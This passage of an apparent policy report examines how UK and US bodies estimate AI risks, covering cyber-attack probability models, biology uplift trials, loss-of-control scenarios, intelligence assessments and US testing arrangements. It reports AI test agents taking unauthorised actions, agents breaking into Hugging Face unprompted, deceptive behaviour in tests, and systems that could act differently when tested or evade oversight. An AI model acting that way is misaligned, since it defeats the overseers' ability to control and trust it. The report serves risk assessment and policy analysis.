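Finally, success on "The Last Ones" means stealing a database, which is far less harmful than cutting off a town's water. Specialists also disagree about what should count as catastrophic harm. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that cyber attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year worldwide, which the survey counted as catastrophic. Even if that is right, those losses would not produce a top score in the NSRA, which rates a single event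 mainly by its effects on the UK. Thousands of separate frauds could therefore cost the country more than one dramatic attack without appearing in the NSRA as an emergency.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers try to use AI models against British utilities 20 times a year, and one attempt in a thousand causes an emergency as bad as the scenario in the register. That success rate is 300 times lower than the one in AISI's April test because the attackers also have to get past the obstacles the test left out.

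| What has to happen in each attempt | Invented chance | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers obtain a capable model and get round its safeguards | 50% | AISI's safeguard tests, intelligence reports |
| They get into the utility's network | 10% | Records of past attacks |
| The model can take over the network if nobody intervenes | 30% | AISI's mock networks |
| The defenders fail to stop it | 20% | Tests on defended networks, past attacks |
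| The disruption is as bad as in the scenario | 33% | Engineers, the department that owns the risk |
| All five | 0.1% | |

AISI's attack test supplies only the third row. An official who used 30% directly as the success rate would conclude that an emergency within two years was almost certain.

The chance of at least one emergency over *t* years is:

probability = 1 − exp(−attempts per year × success per attempt × *t*)

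The part in brackets, without its minus sign, is the expected number of emergencies, here 20 × 0.001 × 2, or 0.04. The exponential function, exp, turns this number into a probability that can't exceed 100%. In this case the probability is 3.9%. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the success rate, the expected number rises sixfold to 0.24 and the probability rises to 21.3%.

| Invented assumptions | Expected emergencies in two years | Chance of at least one | NSRA likelihood score |
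|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts a year, 0.1% succeed | 0.04 | 3.9% | 3 |
| 40 attempts a year, 0.3% succeed | 0.24 | 21.3% | 4 |
| 20 attempts a year, success starts at 0.1% and doubles every six months | 0.22 | 19.5% | 4 |
| 20 attempts a year, 0.01% succeed | 0.004 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 20 attempts a year, 1% succeed | 0.4 | 33% | 5 |

Under the UK government's probability bands of 1–5% and 5–25%, a sixfold increase in danger would raise this risk's score by only one point. The change in score depends partly on where the risk starts. A risk that began at 4.8% would rise to about 26% and gain two points, while one that began above 25% would gain none, because it already has the top score. Ministers who saw only the scores could mistake a large change for a small one or miss it altogether.

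The scores are also very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows well. If the success rate were ten times lower or higher than 0.1%, the risk could score anything from 2 to 5. Sampling error in AISI's test has a similar but smaller effect. Putting the ends of the 7–65% interval into the third row of the chain gives a two-year probability of between 0.9% and 8.3%, which covers scores of 2, 3 and 4. Running the test a hundred times instead of ten would narrow this range, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in the other four rows.

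The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that the rates stay constant. AI makes both assumptions less reliable. Many utilities may use the same vulnerable software, so one newly discovered flaw could make several attacks succeed in the same week. If success rates double every six months, growth during the assessment period is enough to raise the score by a point. Real success rates may rise more slowly than test results, but an official who uses only today's rate is assuming that they will not rise at all.

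Experience so far does not help much to choose between these assumptions, because officials should expect a quiet half-year under both. The chance of getting through six months without an emergency is 99% under the first set of assumptions in the table and 94% under the second. This limits the force of a sceptical argument that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported in June 2026: GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

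### Models built by specialists

The most detailed public attempt at this kind of calculation with real data is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the expected annual loss in dollars, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

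Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows where such numbers come from. No public list of the relevant criminal groups exists, so they started from an estimate of 700 ransomware affiliates and narrowed it down. About 200 of these might be ten-person gangs, and 80 of those gangs might target companies of the right size. Of those 80, 32 might both steal and encrypt data, and about ten of the 32 might break in through software flaws. They considered anywhere from one to 40 such gangs plausible. They estimated that each gang made 200 attempts a year, a compromise between 150, calculated from how much work ten people could do, and 350, based on historical data.

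To calculate the success rate, Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of getting through each stage of an attack, given success at the previous one. Most of the nine uncertain stages were individually likely to succeed, but multiplying their probabilities gave an overall success rate of 6.4%. With the most likely value for each input, that works out to about 128 successful attacks a year without any use of AI.

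This rate is 64 times the one in the invented example above, partly because the two calculations count attempts differently. In the ransomware model, an attempt begins only when a gang has found a company with a vulnerable system. Other sources count every automated probe. One of them counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which Murray and colleagues calculated would be about 500 a day for each person involved. If officials combine a success rate from one source with a number of attempts from another that counts them differently, the result could be meaningless even if both figures are sound.

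To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked nine cyber security specialists how each input would change if an AI model could complete particular test tasks. The specialists gave their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so much work that the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware risk model. For the other risk models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

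In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest proportional increase was in invoice fraud, where AI can write personalised emails and gather information on victims. No single input explained the increases across all the models. For state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts said the tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers, but the result was partly an artefact, because the experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out some of the very high values that pull up an average.

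The human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by about 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. A tenfold difference is enough to move a risk by one or two points in the NSRA, so two teams using the same method could easily give ministers different scores.

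Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond to AI, and they assumed that attackers could get past safeguards. Another limitation, particularly for a national risk assessment, is that their method adjusts an existing rate of attacks. If that rate is zero, as it might be for amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant, there is nothing to adjust, and someone has to choose a number from scratch. This is often the case for the most serious scenarios in a risk register.

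Estimates also go out of date. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, experts thought that models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might improve the chances of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5–10%. They said that a model able to solve the most advanced hacking challenges could help criminals significantly more. About a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. The two sets of challenges were not identical, but the 5–10% figure describes older models that attackers now have little reason to use.

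These models help the NSRA mainly by making disagreements specific. If the NCSC and a department give different scores for the same attack, a shared list of inputs would show whether they disagree about the attackers, the defences or the damage. AISI could then design a test for the disputed input, if a test can measure it.

### Two kinds of evidence in biology

In biology, researchers can directly measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that uses AI with one that does not. A randomised trial published in February 2026 did this with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Among the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

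This seems to contradict the finding in AISI's Trends Report that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of people could write such a plan with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds would raise the figure to about 34%, not 47%. That is still a big effect, and AISI also tested some protocols in a laboratory. Models had also passed PhD-level scores on AISI's biology questions, although AISI warned that knowledge alone was "far from sufficient" to match the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

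The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different stages of the same process. AISI tested whether people could produce a workable plan, while the trial tested whether they could do the work. Someone with a good plan can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. If most novices fail because they lack practical skill, better plans would change the final result very little.

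The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. With two groups of nearly equal size, its percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A difference of one person could easily be chance. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

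An official assessing a biological attack could reasonably raise the estimate for planning because of AISI's work and leave the estimate for laboratory work almost unchanged because of the trial. The estimates for obtaining materials, avoiding detection and wanting to kill people have to come from other evidence. Both studies used novices, so they provide little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the novices lacked and may be the greater danger. Because models have improved since mid-2025, the trial needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it for a two-year forecast.

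### Why loss of control resists the calculation

Cyber attacks have attackers, attempts and many past cases, but for loss of control it is unclear what would count as an attempt. It might be each task someone gives an AI agent, each new model a company trains, or each occasion when a system has both a reason and an opportunity to escape supervision.

In another invented example, British organisations give AI agents a million tasks a day, which comes to about 1.8 billion tasks over the five-year period officials use for non-malicious risks. If one task in a billion leads to a national emergency, the chance of at least one emergency is 84%, and the risk gets a likelihood score of 5. If the rate is one in a trillion, the chance is 0.18% and the score is 1. No test could distinguish between these rates. Even if AISI ran 10,000 tests without a failure, it could conclude with 95% confidence only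 that the true rate was below about three in 10,000, which is hundreds of thousands of times higher than one in a billion.

Treating the tasks as independent is also a poor assumption, because thousands of agents may be copies of the same model and share its flaws. Years of safe use could therefore end with many failures at once. Test results may also mislead if a capable system behaves differently when it detects a test, unlike a network, whose weaknesses stay the same during an inspection.

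Smaller incidents provide some data. For example, AISI's own test agents have taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. But officials do not know how many such incidents to expect before one becomes a national emergency, or whether the disaster they fear would develop from this kind of incident. Under the older NSRA guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials could use these incidents as evidence of how a scenario might begin, but not of how likely it is.

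### Scenarios and thresholds instead

Officials could write a loss-of-control scenario and score only its impact. They would decide what the system could reach, how long responders would take to disconnect it and which services would fail in the meantime. This fits the Cabinet Office's aim of preparing for consequences that many emergencies share. But a risk without a likelihood is difficult to compare with floods or pandemics when ministers decide where to spend money. The scenario could also attract too much attention just because it is vivid.

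A wide range of likelihoods might be better than none, and the register already contains a similar range. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government put the likelihood of the digital outage in the 2026 register at 1% to over 25%, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. If officials can publish a range covering three likelihood scores for a computer failure, uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave out loss of control. But the range for loss of control would probably have to be wider, and at some point it would be too wide to help set priorities.

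Capability thresholds don't require an estimate of likelihood. A developer or government decides in advance which precautions must follow if a model can do a certain thing. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber security includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, according to Jackson and colleagues. The United States has used a classified threshold for cyber capability since June 2026. For loss of control, a threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without being prompted. AISI can test for this ability now, but it may be years before anyone can estimate how often it would lead to disaster.

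Murray and colleagues object that a threshold does not measure risk, so nobody can say how much the precautions reduce it or whether they are enough. Jackson and colleagues add that many thresholds depend on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. They prefer to set thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing, where evidence is plentiful. For loss of control, most of the probabilities in such a network would be guesses, and the calculation could make them look more reliable than they are.

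This makes a simple threshold more defensible for loss of control than for cyber attacks. The government could use one to trigger a review without claiming that passing the test makes a disaster likely. If a model passed an agreed test, the risk owner would have to reconsider the scenario within a fixed time and record whether emergency plans needed to change. Even a sensible threshold would fail if AISI never got to test the most capable models, or if no department had to act on the result.

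## What UK intelligence and cyber agencies assess

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but officials learn who would use them in attacks mostly from the intelligence and cyber agencies. MI5 deals with terrorism and hostile states' activities inside the UK, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that works most openly.

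### Who publishes and who briefs

| Body | Main work | Public judgments on AI |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Cyber threats and defences | Assessments, annual reviews and advice |
| MI5 | Terrorism and hostile states | Passages in its head's annual speech |
| Joint Intelligence Committee | Combined assessments for ministers | None known |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Scientific advice to the Ministry of Defence | No known threat judgment |

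The Joint Intelligence Committee brings together senior officials from the agencies and the main departments. Analysts in the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation write its assessments, using reports from every agency. The committee normally keeps them secret, although in August 2013 the government published a letter from the committee's chairman about a chemical attack in Syria. It does not appear to have published anything similar on AI. The defence laboratory answers more technical questions, such as whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work.

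The agencies also brief ministers in person. In October 2026 the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ briefed the Cabinet on AI, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing The Times. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw warning signs and did too little. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review of threats, not a response to an imminent danger. It let the agencies raise AI with the whole Cabinet without first changing a score in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

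### How analysts reach a judgment

Analysts who want to know whether terrorists will use AI to help make a biological weapon might collect intercepted messages, reports from agents, material from seized devices and records of past plots. They use these to judge whether anyone intends to do it and, separately, whether they could. Any report may be false or out of date, so analysts also consider how the source got the information and what else could explain the report.

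LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that McCallum described this case after his annual speech on 13 October 2026. He said many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since the time of the 9/11 attacks but have found them hard to get. Where the intent already exists, AI could increase the threat without anyone becoming more hostile. AISI's finding that AI helps novices plan work with viruses is evidence about ability, but MI5 cannot learn from it whether any group wants to use such a plan.

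Analysts then state how probable the event is. UK agencies use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, which gives each phrase a fixed range.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, presumably because analysts can rarely tell a 75% chance from an 80% one. The National Risk Register widens "highly unlikely" to 5–25% to match one of its score bands.

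Analysts can also say whether their confidence in a judgment is low, moderate or high. They might think an attack likely but have low confidence because they are relying on one source. Ministers need to know both the likelihood and the confidence level. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was.

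AISI can repeat a test to measure how much the result varies. Intelligence judgments about the next two years can't be tested that way, so the only way to check them is to collect many and see how often they come true. Of every ten events that analysts call highly likely, eight or nine should happen. The agencies publish too few precise judgments about AI for outsiders to run this check.

### The NCSC's forecasts since 2024

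The NCSC's main AI forecasts cover about the next two years, the same period the NSRA uses for malicious risks. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, or tricking people into giving them access. A model could write a convincing message without the spelling mistakes that often reveal a fraud. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would help intruders identify the most valuable data to steal.

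By May 2025 the NCSC was more concerned about the spread of tools for breaking into systems. It judged it "highly likely" that a wider range of states and other groups would gain access to them by 2027. It also said that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure "almost certainly" gave attackers more to target. Its press release added that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a software flaw being disclosed and attackers first using it, which would create a growing divide between organisations that could keep up and those that could not.

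The same assessment rated a fully automated, advanced cyber attack as unlikely before 2027, according to ISMS.online, a security software company. The forecast held up well at first, since people still directed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, even though AI did most of the tactical work. Then in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering the attack. Specialists could argue about whether that attack was advanced enough to count. Even if it was, the forecast was not necessarily bad, because "unlikely" on the yardstick means a chance of about one in four to one in three. Officials who took the word to mean that they could ignore the possibility would have been badly prepared.

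In a June 2026 lecture at the think tank RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* takes its title from another of his claims. Over two and a half years, the NCSC's main concern had moved from deceptive emails to attacks on the systems that run essential services.

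In an NCSC statement of August 2026, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse responded to incidents in which frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during tests, some with "human-like deceptive behaviour". He warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough, and told organisations to keep following the NCSC's existing security guidance. He gave no probability of further incidents and did not say which agency should assess them. He also did not name any organisation, although AISI's test agents had caused one of that summer's incidents.

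### The warning about critical infrastructure

The NCSC's best-known warning about AI is in its Annual Review 2026, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, and news organisations have reported it differently. The Straits Times wrote that the UK should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* said repeated attacks were likely and would probably come from Russia, China and other hostile states.

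Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* gives the most precise version, reporting that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in at least one ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure between now and 2028. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means an 80–90% chance, compared with 55–75% for ITPro's "likely". Ransomware is mostly the work of criminals who want money, and ITPro may have combined this judgment with a separate one about hostile states. Eastern Eye also reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that both Russia and China will make AI a more regular part of their cyber operations by 2028.

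Even in this version, the forecast event is much milder than the headline suggests. Critical infrastructure includes food, finance and healthcare as well as power stations, so a gang that used AI-powered malware to lock one hospital's booking system would fulfil the forecast, even if the hospital restored its files the next day.

The NCSC's judgment can be consistent with the July register, which gave its group of cyber attacks a 5–25% chance over two years, because the register's scenarios involve serious national disruption, which only a small proportion of attacks would cause. If a risk owner copied "highly likely" from the Annual Review into the NSRA, the scenario would get the top likelihood score for the wrong reason. To use the forecast properly, the owner would have to ask the NCSC how many such attacks it expects and what share of them might cut off a service.

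The NCSC has better evidence for this than AISI because it deals with real attacks. In the year to 31 August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. These totals do not show how many attackers used AI. The Straits Times reported Andy Burnham as saying that there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the numbers, this is hard to interpret, because the rise could be as small as from two attacks to ten, or could reflect better detection of a method that criminals already used.

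Horne expects "an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Professional Security. He thinks AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses faster and in more places, but has not created new ways to attack. The incident data support this view. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with familiar methods, namely phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in public-facing applications or remote services. This favours the Cabinet Office's approach of adjusting existing cyber scenarios for AI instead of writing a separate AI scenario. The argument does not extend to loss of control, where the AI system itself is the new element.

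### MI5 and systems outside human control

MI5's Director General, Ken McCallum, first raised the risk of losing control of AI in his annual speech in October 2025. He said MI5 had to look ahead to risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (The Independent, 2025). He thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, though he said he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario. He expected MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the subject. He did not estimate how likely loss of control was, and the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the Lords, has described both its likelihood and its impact as uncertain.

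A year later he returned to the subject and distinguished human misuse of AI from risks posed by AI itself, which he called "the alignment problem". He said humans have no experience of facing an actor that can out-think them, and that the problem deserved serious attention, "including in MI5". Among possible misuses, he gave the most weight to biological weapons. He said AI might pass dangerous knowledge to unskilled terrorists or generate new pathogens, though neither had happened yet.

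In the same speech he announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre. MI5 launched the centre at its headquarters in 2026, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. It produces "all-source" assessments, which can combine secret intelligence with technical and public evidence. It draws on expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, relaying Politico. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre sets the national threat level that the government publishes, but MI5 has announced no equivalent level for AI.

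McCallum said the new centre would study emerging trends and help the government decide which AI threats to prioritise, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Ministers would decide how to respond. He also wanted to prevent departments from giving conflicting assessments. The centre is the closest any agency has come to taking on AI risk as a whole, but UA.News lists its subjects as terrorism, state threats and biological weapons. No agency appears to have taken responsibility for loss of control.

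Existing law probably allows MI5 to assess threats from AI systems acting without human direction. The Security Service Act 1989 gives it the general function of protecting national security, and mentions espionage, terrorism and sabotage as particular threats. An AI system that damaged the power grid without human direction could plausibly fall under the general function. Responding to such a threat is a separate task, planned for the National Agentic Security Unit.

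### What AISI gains and risks

Besides contributing to MI5's new centre, AISI has worked with the NCSC on its Zero Energy test and has had a director, Beaumont, who came from GCHQ. McCallum said that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ were working closely with the institute, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). There is less public evidence of joint plans for responding if an AI agent escapes. The agencies and AISI do not appear to have published an agreement on who would investigate, who would contact the developer and who would warn the organisations at risk.

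Information about real attackers could make AISI's tests more useful. For example, ITPro reported that the NCSC has observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open-source models for intelligence needs. Tests of a developer's safeguards cannot show what those actors can do, because anyone who controls a copy of a model can train the safeguards away. AISI could retrain similar models itself and measure what they can do. MI5 could also benefit from AISI's forecasts. McCallum said his specialists study how adversaries might act over the next five years and were finding that AI had shortened those timescales.

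Secure channels also let AISI share details it leaves out of its public reports. But once AISI's evidence becomes part of an MI5 assessment, the whole assessment will probably be secret, including parts that a water company or an MP could safely read. AISI has kept publishing so far. Its report on the mock network and its letter to Burnham both appeared after the centre opened.

The agencies have their own reasons for secrecy. McCallum said the work with AISI was partly about keeping a "capability edge" over the UK's enemies. A model that finds unknown software flaws threatens British networks, but it could also help GCHQ get into foreign ones. AISI might therefore want to warn developers about a technique that an agency wants to keep secret, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. GCHQ has no known power to decide which models are too dangerous to release, whereas the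 director of the US National Security Agency judges which ones pass a classified cyber threshold.

A single agreed assessment can also hide useful disagreement. If AISI thought a model was close to escaping its developer's control and the NCSC disagreed, ministers would learn more from both views than from a compromise. The centre of government could avoid confusion between departments by setting out the disagreement in one document.

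The focus on human enemies may be the hardest bias to correct, because MI5 faces so many. Its caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, CNA reported, and it now devotes more resources to them than at any time since the Cold War. An analyst with a sabotage plot to stop will understandably put off studying an accident that has never happened. McCallum's two speeches make MI5 less likely to forget the subject, but the new centre would need people whose main job is to study failures that no attacker caused. AISI's control and alignment teams are the obvious place to find them.

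## Who tests AI models and assesses the risk in the United States

In the United States, as in the UK, a small technical centre tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The US centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. But in June 2026 President Trump put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling. The Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence community and the White House have some responsibility for assessing national risks, but none produces a close equivalent of the UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

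### CAISI and its three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

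By 12 October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This third name came from Trump's preference for calling the technology "super intelligence". In late September he had ordered government departments to use that term, or "SI", in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that, for now, the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence".

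NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. CAISI leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and represents the United States abroad against regulation that it considers burdensome. AISI is not known to have this last duty.

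Loss of control is not on CAISI's list, and the word "demonstrable" gives officials a reason to put off studying a danger that has not yet occurred. But CAISI does some related work. It has written about AI agents that cheat on tests, and in autumn 2026 it published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation.

### Agreements, tests and money

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, though it may have evaluated the same model more than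 once.

CAISI can also draw on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, set up in November 2024, which brings together specialists from departments including Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Under the new agreements, evaluators from across the government can take part in testing through the taskforce, and some tests can happen in classified settings. This could help in judging, for example, whether a model's advice on nuclear materials is accurate, because CAISI's staff would not need to hold all the necessary secret knowledge themselves. There is little public evidence of what the taskforce has found or who receives its results.

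CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in testing, since CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies and AISI spends part of its budget on grants. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and CAISI would struggle to match AI companies' salaries on its budget.

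CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. A former Anthropic researcher had led it for only a few days in April 2026 when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. His successor resigned within months. The head of NIST was still acting director in early November.

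The White House has taken more control. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November, when the centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

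### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Most of the order concerns cyber defence. For example, the Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can find and fix software flaws. The third section covers frontier models.

Trump's executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks (secret standard tests) for models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department through NIST, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the order with a draft from May and found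 that officials added the commerce secretary to the consultation list only in the final version (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, and the developer has joined the voluntary scheme, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". These are outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The May draft would have allowed the government 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

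The order rules out mandatory licensing. The National Law Review notes that no part of it may be interpreted as requiring a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model. If the NSA found on the twenty-ninth day that a model could break into power companies, officials could ask the developer to wait but could not use the order to compel it. Companies often have reason to agree, since many want government contracts and good relations with the White House. Officials can make such requests without a licensing law. In September they reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US reviewers had seen them.

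Because this is a capability threshold, the NSA can act on a test result much faster than officials could change a score in the NSRA. But the NSA could also designate a model without changing any emergency plan.

Someone also has to test a model before the NSA can decide whether it is covered. Mingyan Liu explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this designation determines which models developers are asked to share for up to 30 days. The first evidence of a model's abilities therefore has to come from other tests, perhaps the developer's own or CAISI's. If a developer underestimated its model, the NSA might not know that it should examine it.

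### The framework and NSA's search for access

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). A White House official said they finished on time and had begun discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But CBS News reported that the White House had not released the framework by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

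*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Access to every model would fit the NSA's new job, because it cannot apply a threshold consistently if some developers stay out. The agency may also want the models for its own intelligence work. Outsiders cannot tell how many developers have given it access, and because the threshold is classified, they might not learn which models have passed it.

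The NSA had a role in testing before Trump's order. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden made the institute at NIST the main contact for developers and told the NSA to build up its ability to run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The main change in 2026 was that an intelligence chief decides which models meet the covered-model threshold, which did not exist under Biden's arrangement.

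Trump issued his own national security memorandum in the same week as the order. He told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to the Hindustan Times. This omission does not end CAISI's agreements, but companies may now get questions about the same model from several agencies.

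### What CAISI still publishes

About a week after Trump signed the order, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that officials, including Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue its internal work. White House officials had also made CAISI take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though there was no report that they had cancelled the agreements.

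Officials disagreed about this. Some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI wanted to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI "czar", warned that excessive testing by any agency could delay new models.

CAISI has published at least one assessment since the reported halt. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. According to NIST, CAISI also tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. Officials may be more willing to publish findings about Chinese models, particularly those that anyone can download, because the results reveal no American company's secrets, but two examples are too few to establish that this is a policy. In August members of Congress asked why the reports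 had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

The halt makes it harder to check how good the tests are, because outside researchers cannot look for mistakes in results that only officials and developers see. They could check the joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that the American and British institutes published in November 2024, which included their methods.

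The position of each body in late 2026 was as follows. Where the evidence is older, the table gives its date.

| Body | Role in testing | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests under voluntary agreements | Still in the Commerce Department; no permanent director in early November |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Brings experts from other agencies into tests | Part of the May agreements; little public evidence of its work since |
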